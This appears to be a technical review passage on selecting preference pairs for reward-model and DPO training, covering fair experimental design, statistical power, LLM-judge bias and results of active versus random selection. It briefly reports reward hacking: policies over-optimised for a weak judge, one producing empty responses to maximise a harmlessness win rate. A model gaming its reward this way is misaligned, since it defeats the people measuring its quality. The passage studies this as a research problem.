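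A developer can also check the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's responses, which requires no labels. If the variance is very low, training is likely to be slow however accurate the reward model is. Measuring on-policy accuracy requires labels, and with 500 held-out comparisons the standard error is about two percentage points, too large to reliably detect a one-point improvement. Even a precise estimate would not show whether the reward model has a rare, exploitable error. The surest way to find such an error is to train a policy and examine its responses.

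## Testing a design by the policy it produces

Training a policy for every design takes a lot of compute, so most studies train only a few. With so few runs, an accidental difference in setup or a lucky random seed can outweigh the effect of the design.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair test varies only the choice of comparisons:

1. Fix the prompts, the starting model, the pool of responses, the label budget and the training recipe.
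2. Let each design choose its comparisons from that pool, and include random selection as one of the designs.
3. Get all the labels from the same source and train one policy on each design's labels.
4. Score all the policies on the same new prompts.
5. Repeat the whole process with new random seeds, starting from the generation of responses.
6. Report how much time and computing each design needed to choose its comparisons.

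When Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models, they kept even the random draws that set the rank of each rejected response the same for all nine. Online training allows less control because the policies soon differ and generate different responses, so a developer can fix only the procedure for generating them.

Comparing a design with random selection shows how much of the gain comes from choosing the pairs. The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report is relative to offline training, which differs from their full method in several ways. Their online method is a fairer baseline because it also generates 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy, but picks the two to label at random. The full method still did better, so choosing pairs by disagreement helped in their set-up. A test of a policy objective should also include a D-optimal design, to isolate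 the effect of the weighting.

Testing designs at several label budgets is better than testing them at one. If random selection needs 5,000 labels to reach a 60% win rate and a second design needs 3,000, the second design saves 40% of the labels. A single test at 20,000 labels might miss this difference because both policies would have stopped improving by then. Every design should also get the same amount of tuning, on prompts kept out of the final evaluation. Asghari and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

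### Scores based on a known reward

In a small simulation, a researcher knows every true reward and can compute the optimality gap exactly, which matches the policy objective more closely than any other score. Simulations also take little enough compute to repeat until even small differences are clear. But the simulated world usually satisfies the design's assumptions. Han and colleagues, for example, built their synthetic tests to follow their theoretical model exactly. A good result in such a test supports the derivation but is little evidence about whether the assumptions hold for a language model.

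Researchers can test a design on real language models by using a strong reward model to simulate people, both to label the training pairs and to score the final policy. Ackermann and colleagues credit this approach to Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation. The simulator should be much larger than the models being trained so that they cannot copy its preferences perfectly, since human preferences are also too complex for a reward model to copy perfectly. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than their policy for this reason.

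Their simulator turns the two rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability and draws the label from it. The labels therefore satisfy the assumption behind most designs, with no cycles and no disagreements between annotators beyond random noise. A policy is also rewarded for learning the simulator's quirks. If the simulator overrates long answers, the design that most quickly teaches the policy to write long answers will look best. Scoring the policies with a second, unrelated reward model would help detect this.

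Comparing designs by reward alone can favour one that merely moves the policy further from the reference policy. Suppose one design's policy has a reward of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 20 from the reference, while another's has a reward of 1.8 and a divergence of 8. If J is the reward minus β times the divergence, then with β = 0.1 the policies score 0 and 1.0, so the second is much better. With β = 0.01 they score 1.80 and 1.72, so the first is slightly better.

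Comparing reward-KL frontiers avoids having to pick one β. A researcher trains policies with several values of β, plots each policy's reward against its divergence, and compares the designs' curves, as Han and colleagues did in their film-review experiments. If one design's curve is higher everywhere, that design is better for every β. If two designs share a curve but end up at different points on it, changing β would have had the same effect as changing the design. An inaccurate reward measure would still make the comparison unreliable.

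### Judges, benchmarks and human votes

Most tasks have no known reward, so researchers often use a strong language model to judge which of two responses is better. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the model picks the trained policy's response. Han and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and counted ties as half a win.

A judge's mistakes usually make differences look smaller. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for judgements of whether an answer is correct, and it carries over to win rates. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people would prefer the policy's response. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge recognises a real win and q₀ the chance that it recognises a real loss. The expected win rate according to the judge is then

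(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

With q₀ = q₁ = 0.8, a true win rate of 52% appears as 51.2%. A biased judge can also create a difference where there is none. If the judge favors the policy's style, so that q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.75, a true win rate of 50% appears as 55%.

Lee and colleagues correct the win rate by estimating q₀ and q₁ from a sample that people have also labelled. This can take more human labels than estimating the win rate from human judgements alone. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the win rate is near 50%, their variance formula implies that getting the standard error down to one percentage point takes about 4,400 human-labelled comparisons, even with unlimited judgements from the model. Asking people directly would take about 2,500 comparisons for the same precision. A developer who only wants to rank two designs can skip the correction if the judge makes the same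 kinds of mistakes on both policies.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that language-model judges favour "student" models trained on data from the judge or a related model. Using the same model to label the data and judge the resulting policy can therefore bias the test.

Capability benchmarks test whether preference training has damaged the model's capabilities. They can reveal a failure that the judge rewards, but they don't measure what people prefer. Many are multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so a model can keep its score while writing worse responses.

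Human votes are the closest measure of what the labels are supposed to achieve. In their six-day experiment on Chatbot Arena, Frick and colleagues collected about 190 votes for each pair of models. The 95% intervals extended about ten rating points on either side, so two models could be distinguished only if they differed by about 14 points, which corresponds to a 52% win rate. Voters can still favor style over substance, and their votes don't account for the KL penalty. Because votes are expensive to collect, Frick and colleagues limited the experiment to nine reward models.

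### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose a judge compares the policies from two designs on n prompts. If the designs are equally good, the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ. For a win rate near 50%, it reduces to

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

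| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |

With 500 prompts, a test has only about a 15% chance of detecting a 52% win rate. With the judge that is right 80% of the time, the number of prompts required rises from 4,900 to about 13,600. Testing the same prompts at several sampling temperatures, as Han and colleagues did, adds less information than testing new prompts, because results for the same prompt are correlated.

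Many studies compare each policy with a common opponent, such as the starting model, and then subtract the two win rates. This doubles the variance if the two sets of results are independent, so detecting a two-point difference near 50% requires about 9,800 prompts. Using the same prompts for both policies reduces the variance if the results are positively correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 brings the number back to 4,900.

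Generating several responses to each prompt also reduces the number of prompts needed. In an example from Miller, the chance of success is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts. Averaging four attempts per prompt then halves the variance, so about 2,450 prompts would be enough to detect a two-point difference. Researchers with a simulated ground truth can remove another source of noise by averaging the preference probabilities, as Asghari and colleagues do, instead of counting wins. If those probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, about 1,800 prompts are enough.

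More prompts don't reduce the noise from training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model three times with each of two preference methods, and the win rates had standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.5 percentage points across seeds. At the larger value, two runs of the same design would typically differ by about two points, and detecting a real two-point difference between designs would take about eight runs of each, even with unlimited prompts. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, so their intervals cover the noise in the votes but not the variation between training runs.

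*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that the spread between repeated runs on the same prompts doesn't show how much the result would change with other prompts. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Prediction noise is larger on most benchmarks, so averaging over answers can make a test much more sensitive. In one comparison of two training runs on 500 programming tasks, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. But checkpoints from one run share the same seed, so they can't replace new runs.

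### Active and random selection in online DPO

Oh and colleagues ran a test that follows most of this procedure. They compared random selection with an active method in online DPO. They kept the prompts, starting models, way of generating responses, number of labels and training steps the same, and averaged each result over three seeds.

The active method first estimates the entropy of the policy's responses to each prompt, by averaging −log π(y | x) over several samples, and keeps the prompts with the highest values. The formula doesn't divide by length, so it favours prompts with long answers. The method then selects, from the prompts it kept, the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward.

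The tests cover harmlessness and helpfulness, with prompts from Anthropic's data, and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The four language models have between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The judges range from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to Skywork, Beaver (a reward model for safety) and three versions of GPT-5. In each test, the same judge labelled the training pairs and computed the win rate over the starting model. Oh and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. A selection of their results:

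| Task, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
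| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection, which had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. When GPT-5 itself was the judge, active selection produced a policy no better than the starting model.

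Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify. They are right when an AI judge supplies cheap labels, but the extra time could be worth it when humans supply them. If an hour on the GPU costs $3 and a human label costs $1, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, so active selection would pay for itself if it saved a single label per cycle. However, it didn't save any labels, which is a stronger argument against the method than the extra time.

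### Rising win rates and collapsing models

With DeBERTa as the judge, Oh and colleagues often saw win rates above 90%, even though benchmark accuracy could fall by more than ten percentage points. The models were over-optimised for a weak judge. The averages over seeds, shown in the DeBERTa row of the table, are less extreme. The failures are obvious in the responses. For example, one model, asked what naphthalene does, replied that an election hadn't been rigged.

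In another run, Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, and after 500 steps all 16 responses in a sample were empty. Its win rate according to Beaver still rose above 70%, presumably because an empty response can't be harmful. Judged by win rate alone, this run would have looked like a success.

Gemma-2B is also the main exception to the negative result. Random selection lowered its accuracy on harmlessness by 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models, even if it doesn't make better use of labels.

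The evidence for this is weak. With Beaver, the three runs using random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 points. One run that lost 28 points and two that hardly changed would produce both that spread and the average, so the exception may depend on a single failed run. Active selection didn't always prevent large losses either, since Gemma-2B lost 9.4 points with it on general instructions. Across all 27 combinations, the spread between seeds suggests that at least one run collapsed in six combinations with random selection and in three with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

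### Why random selection did so well

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to what language models learn before preference training. They argue that a capable model needs only a small adjustment towards the preferred style, and that responses sampled from the current policy are already informative. Random pairs then provide enough variety, and selecting them takes almost no computation.

This could explain a tie, but it doesn't explain why random selection was clearly better with the GPT-5 judges. The selection rule itself may be responsible. A large difference in implied reward means the policy already strongly favours one response. If the label agrees, DPO gives the update little weight (0.05 when the implied difference is 3, compared with 0.5 when it is zero). A label that disagrees would produce a large update, but a reasonably good policy should be wrong about such pairs less often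 than about close ones. Keeping only high-entropy prompts may also have made the training data less varied.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on two datasets and with models of at most 7 billion parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several ways of selecting pairs and reaches a more favourable conclusion about active selection. Oh and colleagues didn't try a D-optimal design, the sign objective or the trace criterion, none of which would choose pairs simply because the implied difference is large. They also report results at only one label budget, where some win rates were already close to 100%, so they could have missed a design that sped up learning early in training.

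## One set of designs scored on both reward model and policy

*ActiveUltraFeedback* has the most direct comparison of reward-model quality with policy quality. It uses several selection rules to choose pairs from the same pool of responses, then trains both a reward model and a DPO policy on each rule's pairs. All training starts from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

### How the rules choose pairs

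Thirty open-weight language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. An ensemble of 20 small networks, which take their features from an existing reward model, predicts the reward of every response, and the spread of its predictions gives a confidence interval. For each prompt, a rule picks one pair of responses. A judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores both from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including truthfulness, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The ensemble learns from the new labels after every 64 prompts.

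The main rules are:

- Random selection draws two of the 30 responses.
- InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability has the widest confidence interval.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) twice draws a plausible reward for every response, and takes the top response from each draw.
- DeltaQwen always prefers the response from Qwen 3 32B to the one from Qwen 3 0.6B, so it needs no labels.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the top response from one draw and the bottom response from another.
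- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest win probability that the confidence intervals allow.

InfoMax and DTS come from research on dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly compares pairs of options to find the best one. DRTS and DeltaUCB are new rules for choosing pairs with a large difference in quality.

### Where the rankings reverse

The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat (AlpacaEval 2). The base model scores 0.506 on these and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains over those scores, and the average difference in the judge's scores between the two responses in a pair:

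| Rule | Policy, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 1.0 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.5 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.224 | 0.3 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 2.8 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 2.6 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, DeltaQwen produces the best policy and by far the worst reward model. InfoMax produces a reward model about as good as random selection does, but a significantly worse policy. A developer who used RewardBench 2 to choose between the two would pick InfoMax and get less than an eighth of DeltaQwen's policy gain.

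Across the six rules, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.09. Without DeltaQwen it is 0.6, which means much of the disagreement comes from one unusual rule. DeltaQwen's pairs always come from the same two models, which may be enough to improve a policy, but they provide little information for training a reward model to score other responses. Still, on three other sets of prompts, DeltaQwen again had the best policy and the worst reward model of the six.

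DRTS and DeltaUCB do well on both measures, but the evidence that they beat random selection is much stronger for policies. The researchers tuned the active rules separately for each measure, using the final benchmarks, so the two scores in a table row may come from different datasets. When they repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average policy gains were still +0.114 and +0.101, but the reward-model gains fell to +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the single run of random selection. The safest reading is that choosing pairs with large quality gaps improved the policy and did not harm the reward model.

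The policy score is also an imperfect measure of the policy objective, because it leaves out the KL penalty and because AlpacaEval 2's large gains dominate the average. Without AlpacaEval 2, the advantage of large gaps is smaller but remains, with average gains of 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random selection.

The two measures also conflict on the choice of labeller. A Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the judge. In early experiments, however, using the Skywork model's scores as labels made the trained policies significantly worse.

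### Labels saved and computing spent

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than policies trained on 60,000 pairs selected at random or by InfoMax or DTS. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection. These counts exclude the comparisons used to train the reward model that supplies the ensemble's features.

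Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, scoring them took another 600, and choosing the pairs took 32. The researchers scored every response in advance so that they could test many rules. A developer would need to score only the chosen pairs, which would take about 40 GPU-hours at the same rate. Using DRTS on 10,000 prompts would then take about 112 GPU-hours. Random selection on 60,000 prompts would take about 80, because it needs only two responses per prompt.

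Active selection therefore saves no computing when a language model supplies the labels. If people supplied them, at the earlier prices of $1 a label and $3 a GPU-hour, active selection would save $50,000 in labels for about $200 of extra computing. This assumes that human labels would work as well as the language model's, which the study didn't test.

### Other training algorithms

The researchers also trained policies with two alternatives to DPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that pulls every implied reward difference towards a fixed target. SimPO drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token. The gains on the four benchmarks changed considerably:

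| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DeltaQwen falls below random selection under both alternatives, and DeltaUCB's lead over random nearly disappears. DRTS has the highest score in the table under both, but under SimPO it leads random selection by only 0.015, about one standard deviation across seeds. Random pairs with SimPO beat every rule with DPO. For a developer using random pairs and DPO, changing the algorithm would have helped more than changing the design, although random selection needed a large dataset to do this well.

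### Evidence for large gaps

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on delta learning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than its own responses. They trained the same Tulu 3 model to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tulu 3's own preference data, which relies on much stronger models, gave an average of 63.0.

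In a smaller test, a model was trained with DPO to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The average number of headings in its responses rose from 5.9 to 81. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. The model learned whether more or fewer headings were better and went far beyond the preferred examples. This helps when more of a quality is always better, but it can also cause over-optimisation.

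Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that the gains from larger gaps levelled off once the average gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Training the policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse than it was before training. DTS also tends to pair two strong responses, which may partly explain its poor results with DPO.

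Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for using pairs with large preference differences because labels are noisy. With only one label per pair, a pair that splits people 55% to 45% looks as certain in training as one that splits them 95% to 5%. They trained a first reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then kept the pairs with the largest absolute difference in its scores. To check the filter, they had GPT-4 compare 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, but with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest.

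A second reward model, trained on the 60% of pairs with the largest differences, led to a PPO policy that beat the dataset's preferred responses 90% of the time, compared with 80% for all the pairs or the best random subset. Yet the reward models had similar accuracy. The filtered data produced larger score differences, and Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance suggests this could speed up policy training. Keeping too few pairs lowered the win rate. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest differences instead, reward-model accuracy fell below 50%.

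A developer can also look for large gaps before buying any labels. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample five responses to each prompt and use a reward model to predict the probability that one response is preferred to another for every pair. The variance of those probabilities is near zero if all the responses are nearly tied. Llama 3.1 8B had a 36.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the half of the UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, compared with 34.9% for a random half. In six other comparisons, choosing prompts by variance scored 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points higher than choosing them by the largest reward gap.

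Guo and colleagues also prove that a prompt with low variance under the current policy's implied rewards can produce only a small DPO gradient. Taken literally, this would prevent DPO from starting, because every implied reward difference is zero at the beginning of training. Their second theorem adds an error term for the disagreement between the policy and the reward model, but at the start this term can be larger than the variance. The experiments support the filter better than the theorems do.

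### Evidence against the largest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reach the opposite conclusion. They use a separate DPO model to compute the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and keep the 10% of labelled pairs with the smallest values. On four datasets, training on these pairs beat training on a random 10% by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points in reward-model accuracy and 0.9 to 1.3 points in the DPO policy's win rate. They argue that near-ties have the most uncertain outcomes and the largest gradients.

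But their filter ranks gaps by signed value, so it selects the most negative gaps first, not near-ties. If the DPO model disagrees with at least 10% of the labels, it disagrees with the label on every pair in the lowest 10%. The results therefore suggest that a model's mistakes can be useful training data, and they don't contradict Lin and colleagues, who rank absolute differences. The gradient argument is also weak, because the gaps come from a different model, and the policy to be trained gives every pair the same weight at the start.

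The most useful pairs may be those of middling value. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a pair's value by how closely its gradient matches the average gradient on validation pairs. Training on the middle third of pairs worked best, while the lowest third made predictions on new pairs worse and the highest third led to overfitting. A version that takes less compute keeps pairs with middling implied reward gaps and middling differences in loss between two models. With Llama 3.1 8B, selecting 64% of the data this way raised the DPO policy's win rate over the starting model from 78% to 84%. A pair that helped one model could also harm another, so no fixed gap size is likely to be best for every policy.

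### Which explanations have been tested

The sign objective favours near-ties, while most of the experiments above favour larger gaps. The conflict comes partly from different goals, since ordering a near-tie correctly hardly affects a benchmark score. But no study has tested whether large-gap rules order near-ties correctly, or tried Zhao and Jun's greedy rule in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* pipeline. InfoMax is a poor substitute for the greedy rule because it ignores the estimated margin and adds up the two responses' uncertainties, even though an error that affects both rewards equally cancels in their difference.

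Label noise can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and Jun's theory assumes that repeated labels average out the noise, which isn't possible with one label per pair. But the judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives a pair the same label every time, and DTS still did badly with DPO. When Geng and colleagues replaced their labels, which always favoured the larger model, with GPT-4o's, about a fifth of the labels changed, but the average score only fell from 63.4 to 62.9. None of these studies tried the obvious experiment of buying several labels for each near-tie.

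The training algorithm matters, since DTS gained 0.023 with DPO and 0.128 with IPO. A calculation suggests why near-ties might suit some training methods better than others. At the start of DPO, each label pushes the policy towards the winner with a weight of 0.5. If people prefer one response with probability p, the average push towards it is p − 0.5. This is 0.025 for a 52.5% preference and 0.45 for a 95% preference, so the clear pair moves the policy 18 times as far in the right direction. But the information factor p(1 − p) is five times as large for the near-tie. Near-ties are therefore more attractive when a model is fitted until it matches the labels as well as possible, and clear pairs are more attractive when training stops early. None of these studies tested this by varying the length of training.

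Knowing the form of the reward may also matter. The sign objective assumes a reward that is linear in fixed features, so a few labels on clear pairs can determine the labels of many others. A network that is still learning its features may need many more clear examples. No study has compared the same rules with fixed and learned features.

The pool of responses has a large effect on the policy gain from DRTS. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* limited the pool to responses from the 15 largest models, the gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. Using the five largest and five smallest models gave 0.090. Responses sampled only from the current policy may not have such large gaps in quality, which could be one reason Oh and colleagues gained nothing by choosing large implied differences in online DPO.
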